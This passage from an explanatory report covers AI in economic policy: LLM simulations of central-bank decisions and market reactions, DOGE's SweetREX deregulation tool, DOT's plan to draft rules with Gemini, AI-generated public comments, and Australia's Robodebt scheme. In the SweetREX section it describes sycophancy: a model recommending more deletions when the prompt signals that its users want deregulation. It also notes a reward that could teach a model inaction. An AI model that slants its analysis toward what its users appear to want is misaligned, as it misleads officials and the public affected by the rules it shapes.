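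The best version of the system predicted the decision correctly at 15 of the 16 meetings in those two years. With so few meetings, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 70% to almost 100%. The simplest version got 14 right, so the improvement comes from one meeting. Always predicting no change would have been right nine times. The best version got the direction right at all 16 meetings, and its one error was a quarter of a percentage point.

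The inputs also made the task easier. They included the probabilities that financial markets gave to each outcome two days before the meeting, and the committee members' own published interest rate forecasts. Hou and colleagues compared their system with a linear regression, a random forest and an older simulated committee, but not with the outcome that markets rated most likely, which would be a natural yardstick. The system was also right about all eight meetings in 2018, but GPT-4o's training data may have included those decisions. Hou and colleagues argue that making the model reason from data reduces this problem, but instructions to reason can't prevent it from reproducing answers from its training data, so meetings held after its training would be a better test.

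A harder test gave much weaker results. Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa (2025), in *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs*, selected 60 meetings from 2000 to 2025, excluding easy stretches in which the committee kept making the same decision. Seven committee members simulated by a language model predicted each decision two weeks ahead, using economic data and the Federal Reserve's regional reports but no market probabilities. They got 31 right, compared with 30 for always predicting no change. They never mistook a rise for a cut, and debate helped somewhat. The model was also smaller than the one Hou and colleagues used, so the gap between the two studies' results has several possible causes.

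Even perfect predictions wouldn't show that the committee had voted well. The label is the committee's actual decision, so a model trained or tested on it is counted as correct when it repeats a mistake. Suppose the committee leaves rates alone when a rise would have prevented two years of high inflation. A model that recommended the rise would be marked wrong. To judge the decision, someone has to estimate what inflation and employment would have been at a different rate, and the record of votes doesn't contain that information.

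Predicting reactions can still help a central bank. Umberto Collodel, an economist at the Central Bank of Malta, had a language model play 30 traders reading transcripts of 293 European Central Bank press conferences (Collodel, 2026, *Interpreting the Interpreter*). The more the simulated traders disagreed about future interest rates, the more real market rates tended to move the next day. The correlation was about 0.5, and the result held on press conferences from 2025 onwards that the model had not seen. Collodel suggests that central banks could use the method to test statements before releasing them. This would be a sensible warning system, but a correlation across past statements doesn't prove that changing a sentence would calm the market.

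### Training a model inside an economic simulator

A more direct approach is to judge a policy by its simulated consequences. Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, describe a system for training a small language model this way. DSGE stands for dynamic stochastic general equilibrium, a standard type of macroeconomic model. Its equations describe how households, firms and policymakers affect one another over time as random shocks hit the economy. The language model sees the state of the economy and how public discussion of it has changed, then chooses an action such as a rate rise of a certain size. The simulator works out the next quarter, and the model receives a reward based on the change in a loss:

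$$\text{loss}_t=\sum_j w_j\left[(x_{j,t+1}-g_j)^2+\dots+(x_{j,t+H}-g_j)^2\right]$$

Here $x_{j,t+1}$ is a variable such as inflation one quarter ahead, $g_j$ is its target, $w_j$ is its weight and $H$ is the number of quarters the loss covers. The weights are another value judgement. In this invented example, a rate rise lowers inflation but deepens a slump:

| Choice | Inflation above target | Output below normal | Loss, equal weights | Loss, inflation counts double | Loss, output counts double |
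|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave rates alone | 2 points | 1% | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Raise rates | 1 point | 2% | 5 | 6 | 9 |

The economics is identical in all three loss columns. The right decision depends entirely on how much the central bank cares about each problem.

Dubey and colleagues haven't yet reported whether the training works, and their main results tables still contain placeholders. They do report checks of the simulators and a test with hand-chosen actions, and that test exposed a problem with the reward. Cutting interest rates is the textbook response to a recession, but in a simulated recession a small cut raised the loss from 216 to 219, and a cut ten times as large raised it to 248. In a simulation with high inflation and weak output, a small rate rise reduced the loss slightly when inflation had extra weight, while a rise ten times as large increased it under standard weights.

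The researchers think this happened because the loss covered too short a period. A policy may do harm at first and help only several quarters later, so a model trained on this reward could learn that doing nothing is safest. They plan to test longer horizons and two training methods, PPO and GRPO. PPO, which the AI Economist also used, learns to estimate how promising each situation is, so it can credit an early decision for a later improvement. GRPO compares several complete runs and gives every decision in a run the same credit. It learns nothing if all the runs score the same.

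### Do adaptive workers escape the Lucas critique?

The Lucas critique is Robert Lucas's 1976 warning about relying on old data after a policy changes. The tax-gaming example illustrates the danger. Under a flat tax, a worker has no reason to alternate between good and bad years, so recorded income is a steady 100 coins a year. An official who applied the new 50% and 10% rates to those records would expect 100 coins of revenue over two years, but the government would get 60 because the worker would start alternating.

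Zheng and colleagues state that their framework doesn't suffer from the Lucas critique, because the workers learn along with the planner. This is partly right, since the workers don't follow a fixed rule copied from old data, and the simulation revealed a response that the official in the example would have missed.

But the workers can adapt only in the ways the designers allowed. They can't hide income, learn a new skill, emigrate or campaign for a lower rate. Their taste for money and dislike of work are also fixed. If a real tax led fewer people to train as engineers, a simulation with fixed skills would not show this, however well its workers learned. DSGE models have a similar limit. They derive behaviour from preferences and technology, which economists hope will stay the same when policy changes, but the derived behaviour is only as realistic as those assumptions.

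Another difficulty with Dubey and colleagues' set-up is that the language model's actions enter the simulator as temporary shocks. The simulated households presumably keep expecting the old policy rule even if the language model has effectively replaced it, whereas real households would eventually notice the change.

Language-model workers can respond in more ways, but they reintroduce part of the problem Lucas described. They learned how people react to taxes from text written under past tax systems, so they have to extrapolate when asked about a tax that no country has tried, much as a regression extrapolates from old data. Karten and colleagues argue that elections mitigate the Lucas critique because the rules can change along with the economy. Elections add a response that the AI Economist lacked, but they don't make the voters' reactions more realistic.

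FedSight is more exposed to this problem because it imitates how a committee behaved in a particular period, and Hou and colleagues accept that its results may not hold after a major political change. Collodel's simulation of traders has the same problem. If the European Central Bank rewrote its statements to reduce simulated disagreement, real traders might start looking for what the smoother wording left out.

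To test a simulator convincingly, researchers would freeze it before a real tax reform, record its forecasts of hours, incomes and revenue, and compare them with what happened. Collodel's check on later press conferences comes closest, but the central bank wasn't using the tool at the time, so traders had nothing new to adapt to. Until a simulator passes such a test, its best use is probably to search for loopholes in a proposed policy. For example, officials could follow up the tax-gaming result by checking whether high earners' incomes became more uneven after past changes in tax rates. A false alarm would waste some of the officials' time, which is much less harmful than imposing a wrong tax schedule on the public.

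## Language models that review and draft US regulations

To turn a policy that works in a simulation into law, the responsible US agency must write it as legal text, explain it publicly and defend the explanation if someone sues. Since 2025, parts of the US government have tried to use language models for much of this writing and for identifying existing rules to repeal.

### How an agency makes a rule

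Congress often leaves the details of statutes to agencies, which fill them in with binding regulations, or rules. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the default procedure. The agency publishes a proposal with an explanation, and anyone may send written comments, which go into a public file called the docket. The agency considers the comments and publishes a final rule, with a preamble that gives its reasons and answers the significant objections. People harmed by the rule can then ask a court to set it aside. Repealing a rule generally takes the same steps as making one.

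Rulemaking can be very slow. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, gives the example of the national limit on fine particles in the air. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took three years to change one number and had to process 700,000 comments. It wrote a 200-page preamble, although the Administrative Procedure Act requires only a "concise" statement. But comments can change rules. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, cites a GAO survey of 52 federal programme offices, almost all of which said that comments had led to at least some substantive changes in their final rules.

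Preambles are long partly because agencies expect lawsuits. Courts must set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, sets out what the Supreme Court means by this. An agency loses if it:

- relied on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider
- entirely overlooked an important part of the problem
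- gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence
- reached a conclusion too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion.

The Court set this test in 1983, in a case about a federal agency's repeal of a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency had repealed the requirement because it doubted that the belts would do much good. It had never considered requiring airbags alone, so the Court rejected the repeal. The justices asked whether the agency's reasons supported its decision, not whether airbags were good policy.

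Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges no longer accept an agency's reading of a statute just because the text is ambiguous.

Courts have also reviewed agencies' use of computer models to set standards. The agency must give a full analytical defence of the model, and it remains responsible for the policy decision. Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, argues that an agency must therefore independently confirm the reasoning in a language model's output, not just proofread it. He admits that this argument hasn't been tested in court.

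### SweetREX and the default of deletion

In the summer of 2025, staff at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) saw a presentation about SweetREX, a tool for the "extermination" of housing rules. The tool came from Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which wanted AI to help eliminate half of all federal regulations. It is named after Christopher Sweet, a DOGE associate whom the Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA* describes as a third-year economics undergraduate. SweetREX runs mainly on Google's Gemini model.

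The advocacy group Democracy Forward obtained the presentation and its instructions through freedom-of-information requests. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes a process in which the model analyses every HUD regulation and recommends keeping, deleting or partly deleting each one. Lawyers review the recommendations, and agency staff make the final decision. DOGE assured HUD that its programme groups would stay in control throughout.

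The instructions to reviewers undercut that assurance. In them, DOGE wrote, "We start with the position that the proposed regulatory eliminations are the default case." DOGE asked reviewers who disagreed to note it in a spreadsheet and explain why, but did not ask those who agreed to give a reason.

A default like this matters most when reviewers are short of time. Suppose the model recommends deleting 500 sections, of which 400 really are obsolete and 100 are still needed. The lawyers have time to examine 200 of them, picked at random, and they judge every one correctly. The default settles what happens to the other 300:

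| What happens to unexamined sections | Needed sections deleted | Obsolete sections kept |
|---|---|---|
| They go unless someone objects | 60 | 0 |
| They stay unless someone approves the deletion | 0 | 240 |

The model and the lawyers perform equally well in both rows. The choice between the rows is a policy decision about housing, which DOGE made in the instructions for a spreadsheet. Someone who thinks old rules mostly do harm might prefer the first row, and the usual practice of leaving rules in place until someone reviews them is also a default with its own drawbacks.

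HUD's process also reversed the legal burden. Its reviewers had to justify keeping a rule, whereas a court reviewing a repeal will ask why the agency dropped it. If reviewers leave the column for their reasons blank, the only reasons given for the repeal are the model's. *Notice & Comment*, an administrative law blog, reports that DOGE proposed 12 minutes of human review for each AI-generated deregulatory proposal. At that pace, one lawyer could review all 500 deletions in 100 hours, but 12 minutes is hardly enough to read a section, the underlying statute and the model's argument, let alone identify what the model left out.

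The default may affect the model as well as the reviewers. Language models tend to produce answers that match the views of the people who prompt them, which is known as sycophancy. A person familiar with the documents told FedScoop that a model will recommend more deletions if its input suggests that its users want deregulation. This is plausible, but nobody has published a test of SweetREX that could confirm it. HUD could easily run one by giving the model the same sections twice, once with neutral instructions and once with DOGE's, and counting how many recommendations change.

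The tool's legal criteria are another weakness. DOGE's criteria for determining compliance included *Loper Bright*, which makes rules without a clear basis in statute easier to challenge, so it is reasonable to look for such rules. But the Court only loosely described the ways Congress can leave a matter to an agency's discretion, and a former Labor Department official told FedScoop that a language model couldn't feasibly make reasoned judgements about them. That may be too strong, since models have improved quickly at legal analysis. However, experienced lawyers disagree about these questions, so HUD would have no agreed answers to use in checking a thousand of the model's opinions.

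### 100,000 comments in 2.4 hours

DOGE estimated that SweetREX would cut rulemaking time by at least 90%. For a proposal with more than 100,000 comments, analysis and review would take 2.4 hours instead of about 36.

The former Labor Department official called DOGE's baseline "wildly incorrect". Even for rules the department wanted to issue fairly quickly, this work often took weeks. The arithmetic supports the official. One person reviewing 100,000 comments in 36 hours would have 1.3 seconds for each, and a team of ten would have 13 seconds. Reviewing at either speed is possible only if most of the comments are copies of the same letter.

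If people need three weeks, a tool that needs 2.4 hours saves far more time than DOGE claimed. But if DOGE's estimate for the existing work is that inaccurate, there is little reason to trust its figure for the new tool. At a minute per comment, a person could read 144 comments in 2.4 hours, or about one in 700. The model would do nearly all the reading and make nearly all the judgements about which comments matter.

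It isn't clear how much HUD has used SweetREX. The Center for Progressive Reform writes that DOGE used the tool to review more than a thousand HUD regulatory sections, and that the tool reportedly wrote all the deregulations at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. But according to FedScoop, the documents don't show whether HUD wrote or repealed any rule because of the tool's recommendations. HUD didn't answer FedScoop's questions, and its public inventory of AI uses doesn't list SweetREX. The Treasury Department, however, reported its own tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents to do so.

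### What the Administrative Conference advised

The aim of clearing out old rules is respectable and long predates DOGE. Agencies are supposed to review their existing rules but often lack the staff. In June 2023, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, addressed this problem in Recommendation 2023-3. The recommendation, published in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2023), encourages agencies to consider algorithmic tools for finding outdated or redundant rules, typos, incorrect cross-references and overlapping standards. It adds that such tools may find problems that agencies would otherwise miss.

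The Conference deliberately left out harder tasks, such as identifying rules to change, strengthen or eliminate to serve a statute's goals or reduce burdens. It thought the risks and benefits of using algorithms for these tasks were still unclear. SweetREX's central task is among the tasks the Conference declined to endorse.

If a tool reports that a housing rule cites a section that no longer exists, an official can check this in a minute. Checking a report that the rule is an unnecessary burden takes more work, because the official has to find out whom the rule protects, what it costs and what Congress wanted. Ascher (2026) argues more generally, in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, that agencies shouldn't use a language model where checking its answer takes as much work as doing the task from scratch. For example, a lawyer can check whether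 a rule fits one court decision, but would struggle to check a model's conclusion that it fits all of them.

The Conference also wanted agencies to train the staff who use these tools and to have decision-makers assess the output carefully before relying on it. If a tool's analysis influences a new rulemaking, the agency should disclose this and explain how the tool contributed. The advice isn't binding. It also predates current models, which can do much more than find broken cross-references, so the Conference might well set different limits today. But better models, if anything, strengthen the case for disclosure, because officials will be tempted to leave more of the decision to them.

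### The transportation department's plan

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation (DOT) planned to draft new rules with Gemini. The department's responsibilities include rules for aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals. At a demonstration the month before, the presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, later told a meeting that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted it to take 30 days to go from an idea to a complete draft ready for review by the White House's regulatory office.

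According to the meeting notes, Zerzan also said that the department didn't need perfect rules, or even very good ones. "We want good enough," he said, and added, "We're flooding the zone."

"Good enough" can be a defensible standard. Courts don't require the best possible rule, and a rule that updates a form or restores an earlier text doesn't need three years of revision. But courts do check the reasoning behind a rule, and the presenter at the demonstration seems to have thought little of that. One employee recalled him saying that preambles are mostly "word salad". When he typed in a topic from the audience, Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. A staff member recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the part people have to obey.

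Faster drafting also saves less time than the 20-minute figure suggests. If a rule takes 36 months, including six months of writing, eliminating the writing time still leaves 30 months of gathering evidence, consulting other agencies, waiting for comments and answering them. An agency can shorten the remaining work only by using AI for those steps too, or by doing less of them.

Supporters of the plan can point to a real shortage of staff. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since President Trump's return to office. The shortage makes help more useful, but it also leaves fewer people who can spot errors. Mike Horton, formerly the department's acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to "having a high school intern that's doing your rulemaking". That comparison understates what current models can do. *Don’t Believe the Hype*, Skerry's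 memo from the consumer group Public Citizen, also understates it by comparing them to a smartphone's predictive text. A model can draw on far more law than an intern can, but it can still omit an engineering problem that nobody mentioned in the prompt.

Ascher is very critical of the department's plan, but he thinks models could do a good deal of the work, including reviewing the literature, setting out competing views, finding weaknesses in a draft and improving the prose. He recommends asking the same question more than once, because a model's answers vary and disagreement between them is a sign of uncertainty. He also thinks officials who review an output should see the prompt behind it, so that they can tell whether someone was trying to get a particular answer. Above all, he wants agencies to generate no more text than their staff have time to review. Zerzan's plan had no such limit,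 at least in the notes that ProPublica saw.

Adoption elsewhere is uneven. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, but many have nothing to do with rules. The National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) reviewed the 82 entries in the EPA's inventory and found that practical use was more aspirational than real. Many of the EPA's tools helped with scheduling, comparing documents or technical support.

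### What had reached the courts by late 2026

According to a staff member, the department had already used AI to draft one Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was still unpublished when ProPublica's report came out. The department has issued many rules since. Around the start of July 2026 alone, it restored older rules on airline fees, changed its hearing procedures and proposed looser rules on fare advertising (Mondaq, *A Busy Week For Aviation Regulatory Developments*, 2026). The aviation agency proposed overriding state laws on rest breaks for flight crews. Any of these might contain text by Gemini, but it is also possible that none do.

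On 30 October the passenger group FlyersRights sued the department over a newer rule that reclassifies ten causes of flight delays as outside an airline's control, according to UA.News' *FlyersRights sues US DOT over flight delay reporting rules* (2026). The group argues that the department exceeded its authority and skipped public comment, but doesn't allege that AI wrote any of the rule. Former officials had warned that courts might overturn AI-drafted rules, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), but no lawsuit over such a rule seems to have come to public attention by late 2026.

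The lack of lawsuits doesn't show that the rules are sound. Bridget Dooling, who teaches administrative law at Ohio State University, makes this case in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). A litigant can't challenge a rule over an agency's use of AI without knowing that the agency used it. Agencies don't acknowledge using AI in particular rulemakings, and readers can't reliably recognise AI-written prose. Courts also apply a presumption of regularity, meaning that they assume officials have done their jobs properly unless there is evidence otherwise. Dooling argues that this was tolerable while everyone could assume that agencies wrote their own rules.

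Litigants can still challenge a preamble that contradicts the agency's data or ignores a serious objection, whether a person or a language model wrote it. They lose only the argument that officials never really considered the matter, which is the one argument that would also apply to a draft without errors.

The closest court ruling concerns grants rather than regulations. In 2025 two DOGE staff members gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). ChatGPT flagged grants for a whaling museum that hoped to offer visitors an inclusive experience and for a documentary about a massacre of Black Americans. DOGE adopted the results and cancelled more than 1,400 grants. In May 2026 a federal court found the cancellations unconstitutional (Ascher, 2026, *A Judicial Wake-Up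 Call on Government by AI*). The government had argued that the exchange with ChatGPT merely provided context, but the court replied that the classifications were the government's own because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and defined the criterion.

The court decided the grants case on free speech and equal protection grounds, and different law governs rulemaking. But the principle carries over easily, and an agency that adopts a model's reasons will probably have to defend them as its own. The case also shows why it is important to see the prompt. ChatGPT's answers alone might have looked like clumsy summaries, but together with the question they were direct evidence of what DOGE was trying to do.

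### Models that read what models wrote

Members of the public can also use language models to comment on proposed rules. Fake comments were a problem before these models became widespread. The New York Attorney General found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of net neutrality rules, which required equal treatment of internet traffic, were fake. Skerry describes a more recent case in which Southern California's air pollution authority received over 20,000 AI-generated comments opposing a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances, and then rejected the plan. The sequence alone doesn't prove that the comments changed anyone's mind.

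Honest use of AI will also increase the number of submissions that agencies receive. On ChinaTalk's *The Agentic State*, the host Jordan Schneider said that he had filed one freedom-of-information request in seven years and then five in two weeks. His guest Luukas Ilves, formerly Estonia's chief information officer, expects such increases and thinks governments should redesign their services around AI agents instead of adding barriers. Agencies that already face mass comment campaigns have reason to agree. In *Preserving Democratic Legitimacy in the Application of A.I. to Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, Corcoran (2023) saw language software as a powerful remedy for these campaigns, but warned that it could undermine the purposes of commenting, which include making rules more accurate and agencies more accountable.

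One model can then write the comments, another summarise them and a third draft the reply. Skerry worries about "model collapse", which usually refers to models deteriorating after training on other models' output. Summarising a docket doesn't retrain a model, so the more likely harm is that an important comment gets lost. An agency has to answer a significant objection even if only one person raises it. Suppose 20,000 people send versions of the same complaint about the cost of a new train brake, and one engineer writes that the brake fails below −20°C. A summary that ranks themes by frequency would put the engineer's comment last or leave it out. If the agency relied on that summary, a court could later find that it had overlooked an important part of the problem.

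Ascher suggests checking a model's summaries against a sample of comments that the agency independently considers significant. This is a good idea, but it takes more work than it seems to. If 300 of 100,000 comments are significant, staff who read at random will find one in every 333 and must read about 10,000 to find 30. Even if the model has caught all 30, it could still be missing close to 10% of the rest, since a model with that error rate would pass such a test about 4% of the time:

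$$0.9^{30}\approx 0.04$$

His other, cheaper suggestion is to run the model on the docket of an old rule, where staff have already picked out the comments that mattered, and compare the results. However, the model may have seen the old preamble in training, since it is a public document that includes the agency's answers to the main comments. The simulated Federal Reserve committee had the same weakness. Old dockets also contain few AI-written comments. An agency should therefore prefer recent rules, and could add a few unusual objections of its own to see whether the model picks them out.

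Another post on *Notice & Comment* describes a hypothetical case in which HUD uses AI to draft a repeal, analyse the comments and write the final notice, with a person checking each draft. The process might look more responsive than usual to the public, because a model can reply individually to many more people. But a commenter could not tell from a courteous reply whether anyone at HUD had learned anything from the comments.

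### Better reasons, or better-looking ones?

In 2026, Nick Caputo, who teaches at Johns Hopkins University, and the economist James Broughel debated the use of AI in regulation in the magazine *Pax Machina*. Caputo hopes AI can improve what he calls scrutability, or how easily outsiders can understand a government decision and tell who is responsible for it. He argues that agencies need expertise to govern complicated technologies, but that this expertise makes them hard for courts, Congress and the public to follow. In his account, past reforms added so many records and procedures that these are now hard to follow too. He thinks AI could help by explaining technical material, bringing out the assumptions behind a decision and letting outsiders question a huge record cheaply.

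Broughel replies that agencies lack incentives more than they lack information. In his view, officials mostly make their decisions outside the formal procedures that the public sees, and a language model can then supply a more impressive justification for a choice they have already made. He expects government to become busier without becoming more effective.

Broughel also thinks that AI will damage the information agencies receive. A detailed comment used to require expertise and perhaps a lawyer, so its quality suggested that the sender knew something and had a real stake. Suppose such a comment costs $5,000 to research and write, and has a 20% chance of changing the rule. A firm with $50,000 at stake will write one, because it expects to gain $10,000, but someone with $500 at stake won't. If AI produces an equally polished comment for $5, both will send one. The agency can't tell them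 apart, so it starts to discount every comment it receives. Once the firm's chance of changing the rule drops to 2%, its expected gain is $1,000, which doesn't cover the $5,000 cost of real research.

This is the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't recognise a good used car won't pay extra for one, so owners of good cars stop selling. The worry is serious, but the old filter also kept out knowledgeable people who couldn't afford a lawyer, and Broughel accepts that the largest firms have long dominated commenting. HUD benefits if a tenant can now explain clearly why a housing rule fails in practice. Agencies could also stop judging comments by their polish and give more weight to claims they can check, such as test results or conditions at a named site an inspector can visit.

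In a note responding to Broughel's essay, Caputo agrees that agencies might put on "scrutability theater", that they need the right incentives and that the law will probably have to change. But he thinks powerful AI could help create those incentives, because Congress, courts and the public could use it to examine agency decisions directly. An agency has reason to avoid contradictions in its preamble if it expects many readers to find them.

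This answers part of Broughel's objection. A critic's model can compare a preamble with the docket and find an unanswered comment or a figure that doesn't match the data, but it can't find a reason that officials left out of the docket. If HUD had repealed a rule on SweetREX's advice, the published notice wouldn't have revealed the instruction to treat deletion as the default. That instruction became public because Democracy Forward asked for the documents.

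Caputo's legal proposals would help more here than his technological ones. He wants the record of each decision to include a dossier on any AI system the agency used, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. He also wants courts to defer to agencies that have audited their systems against set standards. The dossier should also include the prompts and the reviewers' instructions, because an audit could show that a model summarises housing rules accurately without revealing that someone had told the reviewers to presume deletion. Broughel's point about incentives still holds, because no dossier would cover a conversation in which officials settled the outcome before anyone used the software.

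If agencies disclosed which rules they had drafted with AI, researchers could begin to test whether it improves the agencies' reasons or only makes them look better. If the reasons improve, courts should overturn fewer of these rules, and public comments should still change them as often as they changed other rules in GAO's survey. If only the appearance improves, agencies should write longer replies to comments but leave the rules as they first proposed them.

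## Automated debt notices in Australia: Robodebt

Robodebt used simple arithmetic and no machine learning. From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government divided people's yearly incomes into equal fortnights and used the results to demand money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients. This report includes the scheme because the government built a policy choice into software without lawful authority or a working check on the results, and a more accurate model wouldn't have fixed either problem.

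The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits, ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for welfare policy. In 2022 a new government set up a royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, under the former judge Catherine Holmes. The commission heard 115 witnesses and obtained over 958,000 government documents, so how the scheme worked is unusually well known.

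### From a yearly income to a debt

Welfare recipients reported their earnings each fortnight, and the law based their benefit on their actual earnings in that fortnight. Employers told the tax office what they paid each worker over a year or a stated period of employment. The Department of Human Services had compared the two sets of records for years. According to the commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), staff used to review about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply more exact pay records.

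Robodebt replaced most of this work with an automated process:

1. Software compared the employer's figure with the income the person had reported.
2. If the two differed, a letter told the person to go online and explain.
3. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period.
4. If the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid in a fortnight, the software recorded an overpayment and DHS set about recovering it.

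Suppose a benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 a fortnight (all sums here are in Australian dollars). Someone earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and correctly reports no income for the next 13 fortnights on benefit. The year's income is $26,000, or an average of $1,000 a fortnight. The software assumes that the person earned $1,000 in each fortnight on benefit, so it calculates an overpayment per fortnight of

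$$0.5\times(\$1{,}000-\$150)=\$425$$

Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of $5,525, or $6,077.50 with the 10% penalty that DHS could add, although the true debt is zero.

Suppose someone else earned $1,000 in every fortnight of the year, including 13 fortnights on benefit, without reporting it to DHS. The tax office would hold the same total of $26,000 and DHS would hold the same reports of no income, but this person really would owe $5,525. DHS could not tell these two people apart using the yearly total alone, so it needed their payslips.

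The software would have avoided the error in this example if the employer had stated the exact 26 weeks of work, because it would have put $2,000 in each working fortnight and nothing in the others. But employers didn't have to give a period more precise than the financial year. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University who analysed the scheme for the commission, explained on Austaxpolicy that averaging assumed stable earnings, which many people without standard full-time hours don't have. Averaging suited students especially badly, because the Australian tax year starts in the middle of the academic year. Whiteford had warned about averaging in 2017, and told the ANU Reporter he had thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

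### Asking people to disprove a debt

A creditor normally has to prove that a debt exists. Robodebt reversed this burden, so recipients had to show that they didn't owe the sum the software had calculated. DHS asked them to disprove its own estimate of wages they had earned up to five years earlier. The US Internal Revenue Service also disallows a tax credit when a taxpayer doesn't answer its letter, but it is asking the taxpayer to support their own claim.

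DHS had told recipients on its website to keep payslips for only six months. Some former employers had closed, and some people didn't want to tell an old boss that they had been on welfare. DHS had left its compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online, which was cheaper. It also wrote to former recipients at old addresses. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. At that rate, about 520,000 of the 866,857 reviews planned for the first three financial years would have gone unanswered, and the software would have applied averaging by default. DOGE similarly made deletion the default for US housing rules that nobody had time to examine.

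The letter asked people to confirm their employer's name and the amount earned. Many who replied confirmed the amount because it was their true income for the year, but nobody had warned them that DHS would then average it. The software also sometimes failed to match two versions of an employer's name and counted the same wages twice. DHS launched the online system nationally in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots or testing the screens on users.

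DHS based its expected savings on the mistaken assumption that the files it had never examined also held large debts. The 866,857 reviews average about 289,000 per financial year, 14 times as many as before. Staff had already examined the 20,000 or so most suspicious files for each year, and the commission thought most of the money had probably come from these. A discrepancy in the remaining files also didn't always mean an overpayment.

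### Legal warnings and the final bill

DSS's in-house lawyers advised in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and its policy staff gave similar advice. The Law Society Journal reports that the commission found no evidence that DSS passed this advice to DHS at the time. But by February 2015, DHS was telling ministers that DSS thought the scheme would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, agreed on 20 February that the departments should work on the necessary changes to policy and law.

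By 3 March the draft proposal for Cabinet said no legislation was needed. It didn't mention averaging, and falsely stated that the way DHS assessed income wouldn't change. Cabinet approved the proposal for the May budget. Asking parliament to legislate would have meant defending a retrospective change to people's past entitlements, which the commission was certain would have met opposition.

Several outside bodies could have stopped the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined it in 2017 and recommended clearer letters, help with gathering evidence and a full evaluation before any expansion. Individuals could appeal to a tribunal, but its first-level decisions weren't readily available to the public, so one person's successful appeal did little to help others. The commission found that the Ombudsman, the tribunal, the information commissioner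 and the office that coordinates government legal services were all ineffective in hindering the scheme.

The court case *Amato v Commonwealth* ended the use of income averaging. In November 2019, the government agreed to Federal Court orders declaring the method unlawful. By then, according to Mortgage Business, the government had used it to raise $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government had wrongly recovered over $750 million from 381,000 of them, an average of about $1,970 each.

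In 2021 the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement worth about $1.87 billion, most of it in refunds and cancelled debts. Some reports give $1.2 billion, the value announced in 2020. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation, subject to court approval. The scheme, which was meant to save money, had cost $606 million to run and brought in $785 million by September 2019. Refunding $751 million left the government about $570 million worse off, before compensation. These figures do not measure the fear that recipients described to the commission. A senator also read letters to a parliamentary inquiry from two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving notices.

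### Who answered for it

The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in a passage the prime minister quoted when he released its findings (Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). It also criticised individual ministers, including Stuart Robert, who was in charge when the scheme closed. In its view, he had defended the accuracy of the debts with statistics he knew could not be right. Robert told reporters that he had worked hard to get legal advice and shut the scheme down (Goulburn Post).

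In a sealed chapter, the royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. An independent inspector found that the NACC's head should have stayed out of that decision because he knew one of the six, and the agency then reversed the decision. On 11 March 2026, NACC (2026) announced that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a DHS general manager, had intentionally misled DSS officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. Information Age reports that he did so despite knowing of DSS's 2014 advice. The NACC also found that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. SBS News' *Findings of serious corruption in Robodebt Scheme* reported that Morrison was among the four people cleared and that the government had promised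 to release the sealed chapter.

The royal commission had criticised Morrison more harshly, but the two inquiries applied different standards. A minister who doesn't ask why a legal problem has disappeared from a proposal isn't necessarily dishonest, and the anti-corruption agency found that Morrison had relied on departmental advice. It referred nobody for prosecution because key admissions made during its investigation can't be used in criminal proceedings and the remaining evidence wasn't strong enough (NACC). Some public servants had been fined or demoted in 2024, but none lost their jobs. The last of these findings came nearly 11 years after Cabinet approved the proposal.

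### The reforms by late 2026

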